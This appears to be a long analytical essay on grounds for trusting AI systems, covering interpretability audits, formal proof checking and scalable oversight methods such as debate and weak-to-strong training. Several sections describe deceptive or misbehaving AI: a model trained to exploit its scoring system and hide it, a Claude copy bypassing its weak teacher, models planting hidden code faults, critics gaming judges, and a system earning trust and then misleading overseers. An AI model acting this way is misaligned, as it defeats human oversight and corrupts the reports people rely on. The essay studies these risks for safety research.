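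These figures measure different things, because an AUC is not the share of dangerous cases that the probe would flag. A fairer comparison would set the probe's false alarm rate to match the model's, which was about 16% of harmless cases. If the probe's scores for dangerous and harmless cases both follow bell curves of the same width, the probe would then flag about 97% of dangerous cases. The gap would be about 52 points, so the difference in measures probably matters little.

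It is less clear what the probe detected. A physician wrote 200 of the descriptions, 132 of them dangerous cases, and the other 200 were real patient messages, only 12 of them dangerous. A probe that only detected whether the physician had written a description would still identify dangerous cases with an AUC of about 0.83. The probe did much better than that, but some of its success may have come from differences in writing style. Even if the activations contain information about danger, the model may not be able to use it.

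Basu and colleagues then tried to correct the model's mistakes by changing its activations. Their best method fixed 19 of the 79 cases the model had missed but made it miss 4 of the 65 it had caught. On another model, designed to let people adjust the concepts it uses, the best adjustment to hazard-related concepts fixed 17 of 85 missed cases but introduced errors in 25 of 47 correct ones, which was no better than adjusting concepts at random.

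The results are good evidence that people can detect an error inside a model without being able to repair it, at least in small models with current methods. Detection can still be useful. If the probe works as well on new patients, a clinic could send the probe's warnings directly to a nurse without changing the model.

### When a search finds no hidden goal

In 2025 the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda pointed out that failing to find a hidden goal inside a model does not prove the model has none. The goal might take a form that the search method cannot detect, or lie in a part of the model that nobody examined.

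In experiments at Anthropic, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. An AI auditor could find the cause of the model's behaviour without access to the training data by using a natural language autoencoder that read a layer just before the middle of the model. Explanations from autoencoders that read a layer two-thirds of the way through covered some of the resulting habits but not the scoring system, so an auditor who used only that layer could have missed the underlying goal.

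The verbaliser also needs a lot of computation. It writes about 500 tokens, or pieces of words, for every activation, so examining every point in a text longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 points from each response in one test, they detected less awareness of being tested than the model had openly expressed.

A clear result should reassure people more when the method detects a larger share of hidden goals. Suppose 10 of 100 models have a hidden goal, and the method finds 7 of them with no false alarms. Of the 93 models it clears, 3 have a hidden goal, so a clear result lowers the probability that a model has one from 10% to about 3%. If the method finds only 2 of the 10, the probability falls only to about 8%. Researchers can measure the detection rate on models in which they planted a goal, but goals that arise by accident may be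 harder to find.

### Whether intrinsic grounds depend on tests

An autoencoder, like a probe, deserves trust because of its track record, which includes findings that other methods confirmed. So in practice, an intrinsic ground for trusting a model rests partly on an extrinsic ground for trusting the tool used to inspect it. This seems awkward for people who recommend inspecting models because tests are not enough.

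A tool for inspecting a model can provide useful evidence even if trust in it depends on tests, as trust in microscopes does. Testing the tool also differs from testing the model's outputs, because a tool that reads activations might detect goals that behavioural tests miss. If behavioural tests miss half of all hidden goals and the tool misses 40%, the two together miss 20%, provided their failures are independent. Inspection adds less if both tend to fail on the same models, and nothing if the tool misses every goal that the tests miss.

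This dependence makes intrinsic grounds fallible but not worthless. It also means that inspection cannot entirely escape the limits of testing. A tool tested on small models with planted goals faces its own distribution shift when someone uses it on a large model whose goals nobody planted. Šekrst and Geld observe that the advice to confirm an autoencoder's findings independently is "sound exactly where it is least needed". Auditors can confirm why a model answered in Russian, but they have no independent record of any hidden goals it has.

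Tools for explaining models therefore need to be tested too. In *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, Sanchez and Yu (2026) propose grading them on five levels of evidence. The lower levels require accurate and relevant results, efficient review by independent experts, and explanations that remain stable under small changes. The higher levels require success on dozens of varied tasks and, at the top, new experiments that confirm what the explanations predicted. They rate one method highly, though it explains models much simpler than large neural networks. It identified combinations of genes that may contribute to a heart disease, and biologists reviewed its findings without knowing which combinations it had ranked highly and which were controls.

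In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) defend interpretability but want researchers to judge it by the decisions it makes possible. They cite a robotics project in which researchers identified which training demonstrations had harmed a robot's performance, and achieved leading results with 33% of the original data. They also concede that simpler methods, such as changing the prompt, often control language models better than changing their activations does. Practical success is useful evidence because checking for it reveals which explanations produce no useful results. But a false explanation can suggest a repair that works, so success does not prove that the explanation is true.

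Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, review the whole field and ask whether understanding how models work actually makes them safer. They present the study of internal mechanisms as one approach among many, to be used together with behavioural tests. One risk they identify is false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding, and they consider it an open problem to determine when such understanding is necessary. This position is more modest than the claim that trust always requires understanding, and it fits the evidence better.

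### Whether explanations improve people's decisions

A true explanation is a useful ground for trust only if it helps people accept correct outputs and reject incorrect ones. In many experiments, explanations have instead made people accept more of both. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a large, preregistered controlled experiment in which explanations alone had this effect on people who consulted a language model. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the answers cited sources or when the explanations contradicted themselves.

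Greater acceptance of a model's answers can be harmful. In an invented example, a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. Without explanations, people accept 80% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones, or 56 right and 15 wrong. With explanations, they accept 90% and 70%, or 63 right and 21 wrong. They accept more answers overall, but the share of accepted answers that are right falls from 79% to 75%.

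Warnings do not reliably solve the problem. The same article describes a randomised experiment in which 400 people answered logic questions from a law school admission test or estimated quantities from pictures. The researchers tried a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of the words the model was least certain about, and advice that only implied an answer. Each reduced reliance on wrong answers in at least some conditions, but they generally did not make people's reliance more appropriate. In some conditions, people became more confident after wrongly relying on the model or wrongly ignoring it.

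Sources help only if people check them. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research in which citations increased trust even when they weakly supported the answer. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer than 1% of people who see Google's AI-generated search summaries click through to a source.

Lack and colleagues also argue that written chains of thought make this problem worse. Phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" suggest a careful thinker, so users may credit the system with abilities it has not demonstrated and defer to it. They conclude that people should be actively discouraged from asking models for reasons. Their argument draws on psychology and philosophy rather than a new experiment, and the conclusion seems too strong. The experiment with contradictory explanations suggests that some users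 notice faults in a model's reasoning, which they could not do if the reasoning were hidden.

People's reports of their own trust can also be misleading. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) describes three experiments in which participants gave feedback to systems whose accuracy never changed. Those who worked with a program that located objects in pictures thought it became less accurate over time, while those who worked with programs that sorted texts by topic thought the programs became more accurate. These experiments concerned feedback rather than explanations, but they show that people's impressions of a system can change even when the system does not. This is another reason to record what people do, as Miller recommends.

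Explanations seem most likely to help when they make an answer easier to check. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which people relied less on wrong answers when checking was more worthwhile. In other research it cites, questions that prompted people to think about an answer helped them recognise false claims. But the article also reports that explanations and sources can make people less willing to ask follow-up questions.

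An explanation can help someone check an answer without being faithful to how the model reached it. A lawyer who follows a citation and reads the ruling can confirm the answer even if the model added the citation after reaching it. She then has good reason to trust this answer but has learned little about how the model will answer her next question.

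## Trusting answers that can be checked but not followed

Mathematics has the clearest cases of answers that people can trust without trusting the system that gave them. If a program that is often wrong gives 83 × 97 as the factorization of 8,051, anyone can confirm it by multiplying the two numbers. They don't need to know how the program found the factors or how often it was right before.

A proof can give people reason to believe an answer that is hard to confirm directly. It isn't exactly an intrinsic or extrinsic ground for trust, because those are reasons to trust a system rather than to believe one answer. A valid proof is just as good if it comes from an opaque system, or even from one that developers have found to be deceptive. But people can use a proof only if they can tell whether it is valid, so they have to trust whoever or whatever checks it.

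Checking by human referees may not be enough to warrant trust in a proof when its source is unreliable. Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 proofs, of which 900 are wrong, and referees accept all the correct ones but miss the error in 5% of the wrong ones. They accept 100 correct proofs and 45 wrong ones, so nearly a third of the accepted proofs are wrong. If careful mathematicians had written the proofs and only 50 were wrong, the same referees would accept just two or three wrong ones.

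### How a proof assistant checks a proof

A proof assistant is a program, such as Lean, that checks every step of a formally written proof. The work has four stages:

1. Someone writes the statement in Lean's formal language and defines the terms in it.
2. A person or an AI system writes a proof, often with commands that fill in routine steps automatically.
3. Lean expands the proof into a complete record, in which every step rests on a rule of logic, an axiom, a definition or an earlier theorem.
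4. A small program called the kernel goes through the record and confirms that each step follows. If any step fails, the kernel rejects the proof.

A simple example is the statement that the sum of two even numbers is even. Formally, if a = 2k and b = 2m for whole numbers k and m, then a + b = 2j for some whole number j. The proof sets j = k + m. The kernel replaces a and b with 2k and 2m, as the assumptions allow, which leaves 2k + 2m = 2(k + m), a case of a law in Lean's library. If the proof set j = k × m instead, the remaining equation would be 2k + 2m = 2(k × m). No law supports that equation, so the kernel would reject the proof. The result of this check does not depend on who wrote the proof or whether anyone finds the argument illuminating.

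### What people still have to trust

People who accept the verdict have to trust the kernel, and they can have both intrinsic and extrinsic grounds for doing so, because it is small enough for programmers to read and understand and it has a record of use. They therefore rely on a small transparent system instead of a large opaque one. However, the kernel's record comes largely from people who were trying to write correct proofs. An AI system trained to get proofs accepted might find a bug that honest mathematicians would never meet. A second kernel written separately by other programmers gives some protection, because a false proof would have to get past both. Running the check on several computers guards against hardware faults.

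It is harder to make sure that the formal statement matches the question people meant to ask, since the kernel checks only what they wrote. Suppose engineers want to prove that an insulin pump never gives more than 10 units in an hour. They write the formal statement that every dose is at most 10 units, an AI system proves it, and the kernel accepts the proof. But the pump can give a dose every five minutes, so it could deliver 120 units in an hour. Because the proof is correct, the engineers could discover the problem only by comparing the statement with what they wanted the pump to do.

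A statement can also be true only because nothing fits its description. For example, "Every circuit that does this task is large" is true if no circuit can do the task. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research that AI has translated into Lean, carries a warning that people still need to verify whether the formal statements are faithful to the originals. This takes expertise, but much less work than checking the proofs, because people have to read only the statements and the definitions they use.

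### The exponent of matrix multiplication

OpenAI's 2026 work on matrix multiplication shows how far people can rely on a proof they have not followed. Matrices are tables of numbers, and the schoolbook method takes about n³ multiplications to multiply two matrices with n rows and n columns. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs only about n^2.81 operations. The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the smallest power that such methods can approach. It is at least 2, because any method has to output n² numbers. Many researchers expected it to be exactly 2, but by 2024 they had shown only that it was at most about 2.371.

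On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a proof by one of its internal models that ω is exactly 9/4. For very large matrices, doubling n therefore multiplies the work of the best methods by about 4.8, compared with 8 for the schoolbook method and 4 if ω had been 2, the expected answer.

The result consists of an upper bound, which shows that methods can get arbitrarily close to 9/4, and a lower bound, which shows that none can do better. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) outlines a proof by contradiction for the lower bound. If a method beat 9/4 by a fixed margin, repeated use of it could shrink certain networks that test whether all the words in a list are different. But a separate argument shows that these networks cannot shrink below a certain size, so no such method exists.

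According to Maier, the statement that Lean checked is short and readable. It describes a method as a sequence of additions, subtractions and multiplications, counts each as one operation, and requires the output to equal the matrix product exactly. The theorem is that the exponent equals 9/4 over every field, meaning every number system with the usual four operations. The manuscript also allows methods that divide, and it gives a minimum number of multiplications and divisions for each size of matrix. Leaving division out of the Lean version matters little for the exponent, since Strassen showed in 1973 that division does not change it over infinite fields.

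Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) reports that the auditors rebuilt the 257,771-line Lean proof and ran it through two checkers written in different programming languages, both of which accepted it. The proof had no gaps and used only Lean's three standard axioms. The manuscript cites companion papers for one step, but the Lean version proves that step in full.

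The upper bound is better understood than the lower bound. OpenAI published the upper bound in October, and several mathematicians have since found their own proofs or extended it. Shpilka (2026) explained it for other specialists in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. The lower bound takes up most of a 111-page manuscript full of new constructions, and as of 30 November, Maier knew of no specialist who had published an assessment of it.

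Two outside researchers, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, pointed out that the lower bound for networks also has an important consequence for ordinary circuits made of yes-or-no switches. Circuits that test whether all the words in a list are different must grow faster than in proportion to the list. Researchers had tried for decades to prove a limit of this kind, and Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that nobody at OpenAI had noticed this one. OpenAI's Lean proof covered the networks but not the step from circuits to networks, so Go Check Yourself formalised that step. It also proved that circuits for the task exist, so the limit is not true merely because there are no such circuits.

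Much of OpenAI's other mathematics has less support. In October the company published 722 papers after giving its model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) reproduces OpenAI's warning that some results without Lean proofs "could have issues". OpenAI later withdrew three such manuscripts because of a sign error, as Maier recounts. Other papers may contain mistakes that nobody has found yet.

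### Proofs that no person can survey

Philosophers have debated a similar case, the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by reducing the problem to nearly 2,000 configurations, which they checked with more than 1,000 hours of computer time. In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), Thomas Tymoczko argued that mathematicians had always expected a proof to be surveyable, meaning that a person could go through all of it and confirm it. Nobody could do this for the computer's part. He concluded that accepting the theorem meant changing the concept of proof and admitting that knowledge of the theorem was partly empirical, since it depended on a computer experiment.

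Tymoczko imagined mathematicians on Mars who admire a genius called Simon. At first Simon gives ordinary proofs, but later he just reports that he has verified a result, and the others come to accept "Simon says" as a justification. Tymoczko thought appealing to a computer had the same form as appealing to Simon, although people have much better evidence that computers are reliable.

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that people need surveyability to check whether they have a proof, but that it is not part of what makes something a proof. Computers, on his view, extend people's ability to check. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied in the same year that mathematicians had always relied on long calculations, and therefore on evidence that whoever did the calculating was reliable. They concluded that the proof of the four-colour theorem introduced no new kind of evidence.

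Teller's distinction seems right, because a valid argument stays valid even when it is too long to read. Tymoczko was still right that people who accept such a theorem depend on evidence about a machine. In 2005 Georges Gonthier reduced that dependence by completing a proof of the theorem in Coq, another proof assistant. Readers then had to trust only a general checker, which people also used for many other problems, instead of programs written for this one.

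Appel and Haken knew why checking their configurations would settle the four-colour problem, but they could not check them all by hand. The matrix proof, by contrast, uses a strategy that no person devised. People have not surveyed the proof, but specialists may be able to read all 111 pages given time.

Some mathematicians now trust the source of a proof, not just proofs that have been checked. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) writes that it may take years to understand the new solutions, but that he now assumes any proof from OpenAI or Anthropic is correct unless he hears otherwise. He is relying on the companies' authority, but they have repeatedly backed their results with Lean proofs. That record gives him a good extrinsic ground for expecting the next proof to be right. The ground is weaker for results that nobody has formalised, because success on the formalised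 ones does not show how often the others contain a mistake.

### What people lose without understanding

In September 2026, Tao published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), a statement that he and 24 other Fields Medal winners had signed. They accept that AI can solve major problems but object to companies using these problems as a benchmark. They see solving a problem as only a tool and a proxy for conceptual understanding. In the past, a solution usually brought new methods, which mathematicians then discussed and simplified until students could learn them from a textbook. A rapid supply of answers could disrupt this process. The medallists also complain that hurried announcements leave no time to credit earlier work.

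Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, describes in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026) how much people can learn from a problem they fail to solve. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and began looking at the differences between successive cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 differ by 7, 19, 37 and 61. Those numbers differ by 12, 18 and 24, which differ by 6. He found that taking differences n times in the sequence of nth powers always gives a constant, n! (for cubes, 3 × 2 × 1 = 6). He later understood this part of algebra much better because he had discovered it himself. He did not sign the letter because he thinks mathematicians legitimately differ over whether understanding serves problem-solving or the reverse.

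Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) contains sharper criticism. Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, points out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they have not fully digested, and that the classification of finite simple groups fills thousands of pages that no individual can absorb. But many people share the understanding of that classification, whereas there may be nobody to ask about a new AI proof. M. Levent Doğan agrees with the medallists about understanding but blames universities and journals for rewarding the number of papers for decades.

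STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now requires authors to show that they understand their work. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI lets people solve important problems without understanding them or why they matter, so they may be unable to answer basic questions about their own papers. STOC is also concerned about the number of submissions. The 2025 and 2026 conferences each drew about 800, and STOC lists 1,665 for 2027. Each submission now needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the main ideas. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides but must give the talk themselves. Reviewers still mainly judge the paper, but STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow them to reject a submission because of a poor talk, without considering the paper's technical merits.

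That last rule could exclude a correct and important theorem, so it makes sense only if the conference wants more than correct theorems. A clear talk is also weak evidence that a proof is right, since people can sincerely explain an argument that contains an error.

People who can check a proof but not follow it therefore lose mostly understanding, not warrant. Someone who has read the formal statement about matrix multiplication and knows that two checkers accepted the proof has excellent reason to believe it, probably better than for most theorems that only a few referees have read. They may still not know why the exponent is 9/4 instead of 2, or what to try next. Understanding does affect warrant on questions the formal check doesn't cover. People need it to judge whether a statement is the right one and to find mistakes in proofs that nobody has formalised. They also need it to see what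 a result implies, as the overlooked result about circuits shows.

### Questions without a checker

A proof assistant can settle a question only if people can state it precisely and agree on what to assume. Most questions in medicine, policy and ethics don't meet both conditions. Whether a drug will harm a particular patient depends on facts that someone has to observe. Lean could confirm that an argument for a new tax follows from its premises, but people who disagree about the tax usually dispute the premises. Even a correct proof about the insulin pump would apply to the real device only if the sensor and motor worked as the engineers had assumed. AlphaFold2's predictions come without proofs, so biologists have to test them by experiment. Even in mathematics, a checker cannot help when nobody offers a proof. Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem implies that a system people assume to be error-free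 must leave some provable questions unanswered.

A philosophical proposal from April 2026 offers a looser standard that could apply to such questions. It holds that people can trust a model whose outputs can be justified, even if nobody can explain them. Its defenders distinguish motivating reasons, which led someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act whether or not they influenced anyone. An explanation of a model's output has to give motivating reasons, and they argue that methods which approximate a black box afterwards cannot supply them. A justification needs only normative reasons, which people can examine without looking inside the model.

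Checking an answer without following how the model found it works well in mathematics, because a proof is itself a reason to believe the theorem. Justifications in other fields are less secure than a valid proof because new information can undermine them. For example, a good reason to prescribe a drug may no longer hold once a nurse mentions the patient's kidney disease, so a doctor who reads a sound justification still has to ask what it leaves out.

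Judging outputs one at a time can also hide a pattern. Suppose a bank's program refuses 100 applicants because of their large debts but accepts people with equal debts from wealthier districts. Each refusal looks justified, and only comparing many decisions would reveal the unfairness. The proposal therefore supports trust in a particular output better than trust in a model. To trust the model, people would need to know how often its justifications had held up under scrutiny, which is an extrinsic ground.

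In *The Legibility Problem*, Carter asks whether people could use AI-made science at all. He thinks AI systems may develop concepts with no human equivalent and write mainly for each other, leaving their discoveries in output that no institution can interpret. His model is chess, where players trust programs whose moves they often cannot explain. Players have good reason for that trust because they can see that the programs win. People have no comparable evidence for a theory of disease until somebody turns it into a treatment and tests it.

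Carter claims that people cannot deploy discoveries they cannot interpret. His own example of metformin, a diabetes drug, suggests a weaker requirement. Doctors prescribe it, like lithium, without a full account of how it works, but they need to know which patients should take it, at what dose, and what side effects to watch for. A drug discovered by AI could meet this requirement even if nobody could understand the theory behind it, provided that people could make the drug and run a trial. Carter grants that legibility is a matter of degree, and he supports his forecast mostly with analogies and science fiction. The matrix proof is better evidence for his worry about buried discoveries, although outsiders found the result about circuits within two weeks.

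He recommends building systems that translate AI findings into terms people can use. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promises funding for workshops and conferences where people study major AI results, which is a more traditional remedy. Mathematicians can check an explanation of a proof by formalising it and running it through Lean. But if an AI system translated a theory of disease from concepts that no person had, nobody could compare the translation with the original. Doctors would have to judge the translated theory by whether its predictions came true.

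## Trusting systems whose answers people can no longer check

Doctors can judge a theory they don't understand by its predictions, but some answers can't be checked even that way. Suppose a government asks an AI system whether a new method of training the system's successor is safe. The system writes 3,000 pages of analysis and concludes that the method is safe. Officials cannot follow the analysis, they would not dare to test the conclusion by experiment, and the question is too vague for a proof assistant.

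Most discussion of opacity starts from an easier case, in which people already know that a process's output is desirable. *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (Schliesser, 2026) applies Humphreys's notion to such processes. A biologist whose experiments have confirmed an AlphaFold2 prediction is in that position. The officials are worse off because they don't know whether the output is good.

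Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West of the Swiss university EPFL warned in *Science* in June 2026 that AI is outpacing people's understanding of it. TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI* reports that they distinguish two forms of opacity. Operational opacity arises when AI systems repeatedly design and refine other AI systems, so people still see the results but know less and less about what produces them. Interactional opacity arises when AI agents communicate in ways that drift from human language, so their behaviour makes sense within the group but not to people watching.

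Horvitz and West also describe a growing imbalance. Systems that work with people for a long time may build detailed models of those people's fears and need to belong, while people understand the systems less. This would make opacity more dangerous, since a system with a good model of the people judging it could learn what persuades them. Horvitz and West think partial understanding is useful if it reveals risks early, and they don't ask for complete understanding. Their subtler worry is that people will "gradually lose interest in understanding and guiding AI".

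### Looking for one property

The officials could check the analysis for one property, such as an intent to mislead them, without following all of it. Similarly, an auditor can discover payments to a nonexistent supplier without understanding what the company makes. This approach assumes that the property leaves a sign people can recognise even if they can't follow the rest of the analysis.

*Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model using a weak model as its teacher. On mathematics tasks, one copy found a shortcut. Whichever answer came up most often for a problem tended to be right, so the copy ignored the teacher and had the strong model pick that answer. The researchers caught this and disqualified the entry. However complicated the rest of the method was, anyone could recognise the trick by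 noticing that it never used the teacher. But Anthropic expects such checks to become harder, and raises the possibility of an "alien science" whose ideas people cannot verify.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar kind of check. One model hid a fault in a computer program and another inspected the program for anything suspicious. More capable models produced working faults more often, but those faults were no harder to spot. This is encouraging, although the programs were short and people would often have found the faults obvious.

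Even a perfect check for deception would leave honest mistakes. Suppose the officials think there is a 10% chance that the analysis is deceptive and wrong, and a 10% chance that it is honest and wrong. They use a detector that catches 95% of deception and wrongly flags 1% of honest work, about what the best probes have achieved in experiments. If the detector clears the analysis, the chance that the conclusion is wrong falls from 20% to about 12%, and nearly all of the remaining risk is honest error. The detector may also miss unfamiliar kinds of deception.

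### A record on questions that events settle

Some questions that nobody can answer today will be answerable later. The officials could ask the system for hundreds of forecasts about the coming year and later count how many came true. AlphaFold2's results in the CASP contest are a record of this kind.

If the system made 300 correct forecasts in a row, the formula for clean tests would put an upper bound of about 1% on its error rate, but only for similar questions. People can check short-term forecasts first, and a system may predict next month's grain prices from patterns that will not last 30 years. By the time anyone can score a 30-year forecast, developers will have replaced the system many times.

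People also see only the results of the choices they make. If the officials reject a training method because the system rates it as dangerous, they will not see whether it was. The hospital records in the pneumonia project also lacked the results of choices that were not made.

A deceptive system could earn an excellent record and then mislead people about the question that matters most. It could do this without recognising tests, because it could often tell from the question itself whether anyone would ever find out the answer.

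### Extrapolating from easier questions

Developers can train a system on questions that people are able to judge and hope that it will also answer harder ones truthfully. Researchers study this with a weak model in the role of the human teacher and a strong model in the role of the future system. Burns and colleagues introduced the experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained GPT-4 on answers from a model at the level of the much older GPT-2, including its mistakes, and measured how far GPT-4 surpassed its teacher. The usual measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

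PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

The best possible score is what the strong model achieves after training on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the best possible score is 80%, the PGR is 0.5. Burns and colleagues found a PGR of roughly 0.5 on language tasks, which rose to nearly 0.8 when they also rewarded the student for confident predictions. Results were much worse when the student had to learn which chatbot answers people prefer. Burns and colleagues presented their methods as proofs of concept.

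A student model can surpass its teacher if the two have learned different things. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) gives the example of a student with 60% accuracy that learns from a teacher with 70% and reaches 75%. According to *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a mathematical study of simplified networks, the teacher's answers bring out knowledge the strong student already has from earlier training.

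Recent methods recover much more of the gap. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a way to predict which of the weak teacher's answers are correct from its internal states. Training the student on only the answers predicted to be correct worked almost as well as training it on correct answers. In Anthropic's experiment, two human researchers spent seven days on earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The copies of Claude reached 0.97 after another five days.

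The same experiment gives reasons for caution. When the researchers applied Claude's best method to new types of task, the PGR was 0.94 in mathematics but 0.47 in coding. Another of its leading methods reached 0.75 in mathematics but made coding performance worse. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that one of the methods improved a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, by only half a point, which could have been due to chance.

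The copies of Claude could also submit as many attempts as they liked to a server that scored them against the correct answers. People overseeing a system on questions they cannot check will have no such server. The PGR of 0.97 therefore shows that a very good method exists, but it does not show that people could have recognised that method without knowing the answers.

A system trained on human judgements might learn to give correct answers, or it might learn to give the answers that people would judge correct. The two behaviours differ only on questions that people get wrong, and developers cannot tell from the training answers which one the system has learned.

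### Interactive proofs and debate

Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people judge the work of systems more capable than they are, usually with help from other AI. Many of these methods derive from interactive proofs, which computer scientists discovered in the 1980s. In these proofs, a verifier with little computing power can sometimes check the claims of a far more powerful prover by asking questions that the prover cannot predict.

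Matrix multiplication can be verified with a simple random check. Suppose a system claims that C is the product of two matrices, A and B, each with 1,000 rows and columns. Confirming this by the schoolbook method would take a billion multiplications. A verifier can instead pick a random list, r, of 1,000 zeros and ones and compute A(Br) and Cr, which takes about three million. The two results always match if C is correct and differ at least half the time if it is wrong. A wrong answer therefore has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing ten such checks, however capable the system that produced it.

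Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, extend this idea to human verifiers, who make mistakes. They prove that people can keep the risk of accepting a false claim below a chosen level if they know limits on how often a false claim passes a check and how often a person carries out a check wrongly. More checks catch more false claims but also give true ones more chances to fail. For instance, a person who gets 2% of checks wrong will complete ten checks without a mistake only 82% of the time.

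The guarantee holds against any deceptive strategy, and using it doesn't take any knowledge of how the system works. But it requires the two limits, which nobody can supply for most hard questions. If the 3,000-page analysis relies on 10,000 assumptions and one is false, the officials have a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking the false one when they check an assumption at random, and they might not recognise the mistake even then.

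In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed using a second AI system to find the first one's mistakes. The two systems argue before a human judge, and each earns a reward only by winning. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

Their example is counting prime numbers. There are 78,498 primes below one million, but suppose Alice, one of the systems, claims there are 78,499. Bob, her opponent, asks how many she counts in each half of the range. If her figures add up to 78,499, at least one is wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice then has to divide that half in two, and so on. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. The judge does some addition and one easy test to settle a question that would take a person years to answer by hand.

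In theory, debate greatly extends what a limited judge can decide. Irving and colleagues show that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can only make quick checks can settle any problem in a class called PSPACE, which includes finding the best move in a board game with a limited number of turns. A judge who sees only one side's answer can settle only problems whose solutions are quick to check. Irving and colleagues treat this result as an analogy, since neither people nor AI systems play perfectly.

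Refuting a lie in a debate might take far more computation than telling it. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed debates that the honest side can win with limited computation. Debaters may also build arguments whose errors the judge cannot find, and many disputes can't be divided as neatly as a range of numbers.

### What the debate experiments found

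*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on people. Participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, though guessing would have given 50%. Accuracy did not improve when a single adviser argued for one statement, which was true in some cases and false in others. Participants who were highly confident after the debate got about 75% of their answers right.

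When AI models judged the same debates, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not statistically significant.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such differences. In its experiments, one model solved a coding or logic problem, another criticised the solution, and a weaker model judged it. Debate clearly helped in three of five combinations of models, mostly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges tended to summarise its objections without checking them. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but the need to check the critic's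 claims is a serious problem for the officials. Unless the debate leads to a point they can check, they have only the models' conflicting claims to go on.

Developers can also use debate in training. A model trained to please an AI judge may learn to exploit the judge's errors, which researchers call reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Without a critic, the judge's ratings kept rising while the model's accuracy began to fall. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and then stayed high. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the correct answers.

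The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early trials its criticisms grew longer, and it won almost every debate because the judge favoured long texts. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by limiting criticisms to 150 words, but they think hacking the judge probably happens by default. They could recognise the problem because they knew the correct answers.

A less adversarial design may suit weak judges better. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), AI advisers reduce their disagreement to simpler points that the judge can verify. This improved judges' accuracy by 12.9% on average, but the method also depends on finding points the judge can verify.

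### Trusting the helper

A critic capable enough to help may be as opaque as the system it criticises, so people need some reason to trust it as well. One proposal is a chain in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which is then trusted to oversee the next. Small steps make each stage easier, but every stage has to succeed. If each of five stages succeeds 95% of the time, all five will succeed only 77% of the time.

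Engels and colleagues estimated how well such chains would work, using games between overseers and models trying to defeat them. They measured ability with Elo ratings, a chess system in which a player rated 400 points below an opponent should win about 1 game in 11. When the final model was 400 points above the first overseer, the best chain succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate and 10.0% in the game of hidden faults. Success rates were lower against stronger models. These figures are extrapolations from games, but a method that fails about half the time is a poor ground for trusting the last model in the chain.

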